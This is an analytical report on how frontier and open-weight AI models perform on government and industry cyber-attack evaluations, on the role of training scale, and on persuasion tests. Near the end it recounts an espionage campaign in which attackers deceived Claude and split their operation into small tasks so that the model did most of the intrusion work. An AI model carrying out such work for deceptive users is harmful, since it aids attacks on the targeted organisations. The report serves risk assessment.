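An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, meaning available only through their developers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus estimated a gap of 5.7 months.

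AISI measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. On 70 hacking exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which gives the upper figure of 7 months. AISI considers that comparison weaker because it has few such networks.

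The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28, a 45-fold difference. Prices include profit margins, and the sizes of the closed models are secret, so this doesn't prove that the open models are smaller. But margins alone are unlikely to explain a 45-fold difference, so DeepSeek's model most likely does the same work with much less compute. The security exam results from Keppler and colleagues also support this conclusion. A level of skill may first appear in a very large, expensive model, but smaller models can reach it later.

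Open-weight models aren't necessarily small, though. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). It also shows that the gap with closed models can be wider than a lag of 4 to 7 months suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

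Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares Kimi K3 more favourably with closed models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's CyScenarioBench. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done the same by the summer. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tasks, mainly because they are more reliable over long operations.

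The results conflict less than they seem to. The models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump those two made. If that lag did hold, a skill that first appeared after one tenfold training step would be free to download 10 to 13 months before the next step was complete, since each step takes about 17 months at the recent rate of growth.

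Anyone who downloads such a model can also choose its token budget. A 100-million-token attack on AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but about 70 attempts with it would cost as much as one with Opus 4.5.

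## Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI bases its time horizons on hacking exercises that each test one skill. But an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of steps across many machines, which can take human experts days or weeks. To test models on this, AISI builds simulated networks of computers and services, called cyber ranges, for them to attack.

A model that could complete every step as a separate exercise might still fail on a range. The designers of an exercise have already picked out the problem, whereas on a range the model has to decide which machines to examine, remember what it learned hours earlier, notice when an approach has failed and find another. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that the public exercises AISI first relied on were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do.

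AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, but it completed a full attack on a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

That network, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues describe how the steps form nine milestones, so testers can give credit for completing part of the attack.

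AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares nine models on this range. The oldest is GPT-4o, from 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises. Mythos Preview was the first to reach the end. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had at most 10 million tokens per attempt, while the newer models had up to 100 million in at least some attempts. Comparing results at the full budgets therefore makes the newer models' lead look larger than it would be with equal budgets. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps depends partly on AISI's token limit.

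The averages also allow a rough check on the assumption that a model is equally reliable at every step. If it were, a model that averages 16 steps would complete all 32 in about 21% of attempts, and one that averages 22 would do so in about 46%. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, completed all 32 in none of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, did so in three of ten. Both shortfalls could be due to chance, given so few attempts, but they could also arise because a few steps late in the chain are much harder than the others.

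AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, suggests that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. The model got stuck among the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

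### Gains between two versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May 2026, AISI reported that this version had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to solve both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

This improvement was between checkpoints of the same model, so model size cannot explain it. The newer checkpoint had presumably received some further training, but far less than ten times as much.

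Taken alone, the gain on The Last Ones might be due to chance. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their success counts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower and other testing of the two versions make chance a less likely explanation. Epoch AI describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the April version, which Anthropic released to selected partners, as much stronger.

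Comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could therefore have shown either no difference or a twofold one, depending on which checkpoint Anthropic had supplied. Any estimate of the effect of scale based on comparing two named models has the same weakness.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

After the April results, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

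Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the network's design and the technical report on the results. AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. The simulated company's corporate, management and research systems are separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated protection runs on the machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gives it no other guidance.

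The designers of The Last Ones built an attack route into it, so they knew an attack was possible. They built no such route into Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports secondhand that the NCSC's review of Zero Energy found no complete path to the goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. The medians in the table come from the technical report.

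| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

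Both Astra models have perfect scores, but the later one took little more than a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. Time and cost can therefore show progress even on a range that models always solve. Cost is a less reliable measure of skill than time, because it also depends on OpenAI's token prices.

AISI says the Astra models carried out original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign that the models are better at solving unfamiliar problems on their own. But the earlier ranges are weak evidence of what older models could do, because a model that can follow a planted route has little need to invent one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative, since it faced the same network as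 the Astra models.

### What the ranges leave out

None of the three ranges had active defenders trying to stop the attack, which is their most important omission. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no security team watched the network, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.

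Speed matters much more when defenders are responding. An alert security team would have 15.4 hours to notice the intruder and cut it off in the median run, and about five hours in the fastest. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that attacks like these would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. None of the three ranges can show whether a model that had to avoid detection would still succeed, or how much longer it would take.

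On Zero Energy's network, AISI also disabled a group of Windows security features that protect stored login credentials, because these did not work well on simulated machines. The network's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that had these features on and installed updates promptly would be a harder target, though the results can't show how much harder.

A misconfigured router also gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an intruder had already got in, though the models still had no login details. The Astra results are therefore good evidence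 about moving through a hardened network from the inside, but not about getting into one.

AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test starting positions outside and inside the network. Comparing the two would show how much of the difficulty comes from the first break-in.

Other omissions could make a real network either harder or easier to attack. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and much of their security. It also lacks real users, who make mistakes, and the forgotten old systems that accumulate in real companies. Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warns that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

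AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. One found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by chaining five separate steps, and the tokens cost less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The platform was a live system, so models' multi-step skills do not seem to be confined to simulated networks, but this is a single case and AISI arranged the search itself.

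Despite these limitations, AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better software around the models, a larger budget or guidance from a human expert could improve their performance. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would normally have.

This is convincing about the models' ability on this network, because a test can miss skills that a model has, and each of AISI's possible improvements would tend to raise the score. It is less convincing about real attacks, because the test had no defenders and gave the models an unintended head start, both of which made the task easier. The success rate against well-defended companies could be far below 100% even though the models are more capable than the test showed. Haigh's own estimate is more limited. He thinks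 it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

### From no successes to all of them

The all-or-nothing scoring partly explains why GPT-6 Astra seems to have suddenly gained an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) also reports AISI's caution that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

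Small numbers of runs also exaggerate the change, but not enough to explain it. If Sol made 12 attempts, like the others, its 12 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are compatible with a rate as low as 78%. Even an increase from 22% to 78% multiplies the odds of success by more than 12. If each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds, this change equals about 3.6 doublings of the time horizon. That is 17 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, but OpenAI released the two models about four months apart.

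However, all those runs took place on the same network, Zero Energy. The Astra models can break into it reliably, but that doesn't mean they can break into most hardened networks. If one obstacle stopped Sol every time and the Astra models could always get past it, a single new skill would be enough to raise the success rate from zero to 12 out of 12.

Irregular's tests cover many tasks, so they are a better guide to the size of the overall improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, including planning and recovery from failure.

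| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra scored two to four and a half times as high as Sol wherever either model scored above zero. This is a large improvement for one generation, but Sol was already fairly capable, and Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

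These results are consistent with those from Zero Energy. An average over many networks rises gradually as a model gets past the hardest obstacle on more of them, even if its results on each network change abruptly. AISI happened to build a network whose difficulty lay between the abilities of the two generations. On a network as hard as Irregular's elite challenges, both models might have failed every time, and AISI would have seen no progress.

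Counting partial progress gives more warning than counting only full solutions. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps before any model finished, so the first full solution was not a complete surprise. Zero Energy has no planted route, so it has no planned sequence of steps to count. This makes it more realistic, but also makes it harder to tell whether a model that fails is close to succeeding.

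The jump on Zero Energy doesn't show how much a larger training run contributed, because GPT-6 Astra may also differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its post-training.

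## What happened when developers trained larger models

Comparisons of released models rarely isolate the effect of scale, because developers usually change several things at once. For a few large training runs, though, we can say roughly what changed. OpenAI put most of GPT-4.5's extra compute into pre-training, then probably used less compute for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both seem to combine a larger run with better post-training.

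### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model, but didn't publish its training compute. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* (2025) puts the figure at "possibly 10x" that of GPT-4o, based on OpenAI's remark that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. The estimates in the 2025 persuasion study imply a factor of about 5.5. The name also suggests a tenfold increase over GPT-4, since each whole-number step in the series had meant about a hundredfold increase.

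OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) gives a different tenfold figure, saying that the model improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than 10 times. This figure describes how much OpenAI gets out of each operation, not how many operations it used. If both figures are right, effective compute rose about a hundredfold.

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4.5 with methods similar to those it used for GPT-4o, plus some new ones that used data from smaller models. Unlike o1 and o3-mini, GPT-4.5 was not trained to reason at length before answering. Of the four runs, this one therefore comes closest to testing the effect of pre-training scale alone.

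The extra scale clearly added knowledge. On a test of facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. The gain in hacking ability was less clear. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 over 100 public capture-the-flag exercises and 12 attempts at each. The model solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI rated its cyber risk "Low", the same as GPT-4o's.

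On most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.5 scored below three smaller systems: o1, o3-mini and deep research, a research tool that OpenAI built on a reasoning model. Some of the gaps were large on tasks that, like hacking, require a model to use a computer and recover from mistakes. GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of a set of real software faults, at most 7 points more than GPT-4o and about 30 points less than deep research. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

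Persuasion showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI used two games in which GPT-4o played the target. In MakeMeSay, the persuader has to get the target to say a secret word without the target working out the word. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research won 24%, less than GPT-4o won as the persuader. In MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist and the target has $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research collected more money in total.

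The ranking in MakeMePay depends on whether one counts payments or dollars. GPT-4.5 has a much clearer lead in MakeMeSay, but that test measures influence over GPT-4o, and a model that predicts text unusually well may be good at steering another language model in particular. In tests with human participants, GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than one version of GPT-4o and less persuasive than a later one. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "Medium" for persuasion, up from borderline medium for GPT-4o.

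Pre-training scale seems to have helped GPT-4.5 more in conversation than in hacking, though this isn't certain, because OpenAI also post-trained the model to converse naturally and better understand what users want.

### GPT-5

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before it. Epoch AI credits the newer methods for training reasoning models with a tenfold saving, which would let OpenAI match GPT-4.5's overall performance with roughly $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

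OpenAI could in principle have combined those methods with GPT-4.5's larger scale. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI mostly lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt a great many tasks, and each attempt takes longer and costs more with a larger model. The developer also has to run experiments to find settings that work and design enough good tasks. OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

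Chips were scarce too. To stay on the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. Transformer reports You's estimate that at the start of 2025 OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and that a run of that size would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

"Less compute" here refers only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Also, if a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller one too.

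Epoch AI says GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Their hacking abilities are harder to compare. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4o and o3, and changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag exercises between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore treats the old and new results as separate tests, so no GPT-5 result is comparable with GPT-4.5's 2% score on the professional-level exercises. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion four months before it released GPT-5.

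Better coding probably did make GPT-5 a better hacker than GPT-4.5, but that is an inference from a related skill.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, belongs to a new tier above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the model. Outsiders guess it was near 10²⁷ FLOP, about 48 times the estimate for GPT-4. Training compute in the industry usually grows fivefold a year, so a 48-fold increase takes 2.4 years, and Mythos Preview arrived three years after GPT-4. If the guesses are right, the training run was not unusually large for its date, although it may have been a big step for Anthropic.

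Mythos Preview scored well above earlier Claude models on hacking tests. According to Anthropic's system card (2026), it solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic runs, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic later revised the Opus score to 74%. If Mythos Preview's score needed no such revision, its lead was 9 points rather than 16.

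Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, so its high success rate didn't show that it could exploit many different ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

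Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. Companies did report far more flaws once they had access to Mythos Preview. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

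Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the company's next model in this tier, runs to over 300 pages and lists no test of how persuasive the model is.

### Anthropic's capability index

To see whether progress had sped up, Anthropic built an index of general capability, the AECI, using the method behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It places models and tests on a single scale. In its usual form, the method assumes that

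expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is again an S-shaped curve and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the fit uses all the scores together, it can place a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its numbers don't match Epoch AI's public index.

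Scores for Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 followed a linear trend, rising about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released just after it, scored 1 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

Anthropic also compared the slope before and after a chosen break in the trend. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. If the most recent of the three marks the break, the later segment contains only two models, so one unusual result would determine its slope. Five months is a rough figure because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the index has few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, and a different reasonable selection of tests could raise or lower its score.

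Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), attributes the gap between Mythos Preview and the earlier trend to the model's larger size. A smaller model released at almost the same time still followed that trend, so the cause did not affect all of Anthropic's models. He adds that Anthropic probably took longer than usual between finishing Mythos Preview and evaluating it, which would make it look further ahead for its date.

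Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and says interviews with the staff involved confirmed this. It publishes no details, which it calls "research-sensitive", and concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public. But Anthropic was investigating whether AI had sped up its own development, so it contrasted human research with AI assistance, not with scale. Human research and scale could both explain the gains if, for example, its researchers found a better way to train very large models.

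Opus 4.7 is also an imperfect control, at least for hacking. Anthropic says it experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber skills during training, so some of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on cyber tests may be deliberate.

Later models make a lasting difference between the Mythos and Opus tiers more plausible. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be on the expected trend and found it far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, on tests such as exploit development. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. For one of those tests, ExploitGym, OpenAI published scores of 30.4% for Mythos 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. If the difference came from a one-off trick in post-training, that trick should have reached the Opus models within five months, unless it worked only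 on larger models or Anthropic held it back.

If size explains all 5.8 points, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on how much more compute Mythos Preview used than an Opus model of the same date, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. If it used ten times as much, a tenfold increase would add 5.8 points. If it used four times as much and points rise with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase would add 9.6. Anthropic's trend adds about 19 points in the 17 months that the industry takes to increase training compute tenfold, so on either assumption, half or more of the improvement over that period would come from something other than scale.

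### GPT-6 Astra and its hundred thousand GPUs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, gave a similar number. The article at one point refers to 100,000 server racks instead, but at 72 GPUs per rack that would be over seven million GPUs. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no compute figure.

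Estimating training compute from hardware requires the number of GPUs, their peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieved and the training time. Outsiders have estimates of all four for GPT-4. Transformer cites leaked data that put the run at about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the run achieved a third of that speed, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

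For Astra, only the number of chips is public. A Blackwell GPU, the type OpenAI used, has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. In one month, 100,000 of them running at 30% of peak in 16-bit arithmetic would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In four months at 50% of peak in 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷. The same number of GPUs is therefore consistent with training runs that differ in compute by more than a factor of ten.

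A training run's total compute depends heavily on its length. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site can do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or about 70 in the time it took to train GPT-4. Chip counts from different years also aren't comparable, since one Blackwell GPU does the work of about eight A100s. Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, but he didn't say whether all the GPUs ran for the whole period or how OpenAI divided the compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol's compute is also unknown, so Astra could have used ten times as much as Sol, or the increase could be much smaller.

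### The Critical rating

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites automated tests and expert assessments in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. No OpenAI model had received this rating before. GPT-4.5 was rated Low eighteen months earlier,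 under an older version of the framework.

Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, concluded that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two organisations used different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", which could explain why this appears to contradict OpenAI's own result. OpenAI's experts also knew which browser and operating system they wanted to study, while Irregular ran a fixed set of 226 challenges. A rating of this kind is a judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it can jump between models even if skill rises steadily.

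### Astra and Sol on the same tests

Test scores give a better idea of how much changed. The results in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known browser flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym (known flaws in several kinds of software) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
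| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering), one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SRE-Bench, up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Irregular: FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: vulnerability research | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra's training data may have included discussions of the flaws that ExploitBench tests, which could partly explain its perfect score. To check, OpenAI collected 20 newer flaws. Astra and Sol both did much worse on these, but Astra scored about 3.4 times as high as Sol, which got 11.5% when OpenAI ran it with fewer limits. The original test gave a misleading ratio of seven because it cut Sol off after 300 turns. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

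ExploitGym looks harder partly because many of the flaws it includes can't be turned into a full attack. The test's developers told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% can. If the practical maximum is 65%, Sol achieved 47% of that maximum and Astra achieved 65% of it.

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra scored 88% in one attempt, while Sol scored 69% in up to four, so the improvement is larger than Sol could get from three more attempts.

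Irregular's evasion exercises test whether a model can avoid detection, which matters in real attacks because defenders may be watching. Both models succeeded about half the time, so Astra had plenty of room to improve, but it did not. This is better evidence of a lack of progress than the two zeros on FrontierCyber's elite challenges, since a model can improve and still score zero there. OpenAI's changes between the two models therefore did not improve every part of an attacker's work.

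The gains were uneven outside cybersecurity too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%. But the two models nearly tied on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many general tests (61.2 and 60.9), and on LifeSciBench, a biology test (60.3% and 59.9%). GPT-4.5 had shown nearly the reverse pattern, improving a lot in knowledge but little in hacking or fixing software. If a larger pre-training run were the main difference between Sol and Astra, the gains would probably have been broader. The pattern looks more like the result of reinforcement learning on long computer tasks, possibly applied to a larger model. OpenAI credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together.

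OpenAI's launch results for Astra include five cyber tests and none of persuasion.

### Scale and post-training changed together

GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had perhaps ten times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor but was still rated Low for hacking. GPT-5 then did better at coding with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Scale may still matter for hacking. A larger model may gain more from reinforcement learning than a small one because it starts with more knowledge and succeeds at more of the tasks. The large gains of Mythos Preview and Astra would fit that explanation, but they would also fit if post-training produced nearly all of them.

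Telling these apart would take a small and a large model with older post-training, and a small and a large model with newer post-training. If the larger model's advantage were greater with the newer post-training, then size and post-training would reinforce each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 could roughly serve as the older pair, and an Opus and a Mythos model as the newer one. But the four models come from two developers, were released up to two years apart, and differ in many other aspects of their training. No published test covers all four under the same conditions.

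More cases of this kind would not necessarily separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it pays for a very large run, according to Transformer. The largest runs therefore tend to use the best methods available. Grok 4 may be an exception. Its developer, xAI, pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers blame weaker algorithms.

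Even if a gain clearly came from scale, the gain per tenfold increase in compute would be hard to calculate. Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute range from 5.5 to 10 times its predecessor's, and nobody outside the companies knows the ratio for Mythos Preview or Astra. Developers also seldom publish results from large runs they abandon, so the known cases probably somewhat overstate the benefits of scaling.

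The developers' own persuasion tests cover only one of the four, GPT-4.5. Its 72% win rate is a single result against one target, another OpenAI model.

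## What real attacks and influence campaigns show

A real attacker has to choose victims, get past defenders who may be watching, and make use of what they steal, while a propagandist needs an audience. Several well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show AI helping with this work, but it is usually hard to tell whether a larger model made the difference.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

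In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a few intrusions succeeded.

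The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and built software that split each operation into small tasks for several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check all its results.

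Anthropic doesn't name the version of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's tests. Short tasks with human checks between them probably brought a campaign lasting days within reach of such a model. A model's time horizon can therefore understate what a well-organised attacker can achieve with it.

Anthropic links the campaign to its finding that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, and an older model might well have failed at more of the tasks. But Anthropic does not report testing the group's software with an older model, and the attack relied mostly on standard, freely available tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used no more attack techniques than some low-risk users. Guru, Moix and Klein, who wrote the paper, attribute the difference in risk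 to the software around the model.

### Familiar attacks with less labour

Most attackers use AI less ambitiously. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 Claude accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% were used to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% were used to move through a network the attacker had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Claude improved over the same period, but so did Anthropic's detection, which may explain part of the rise.

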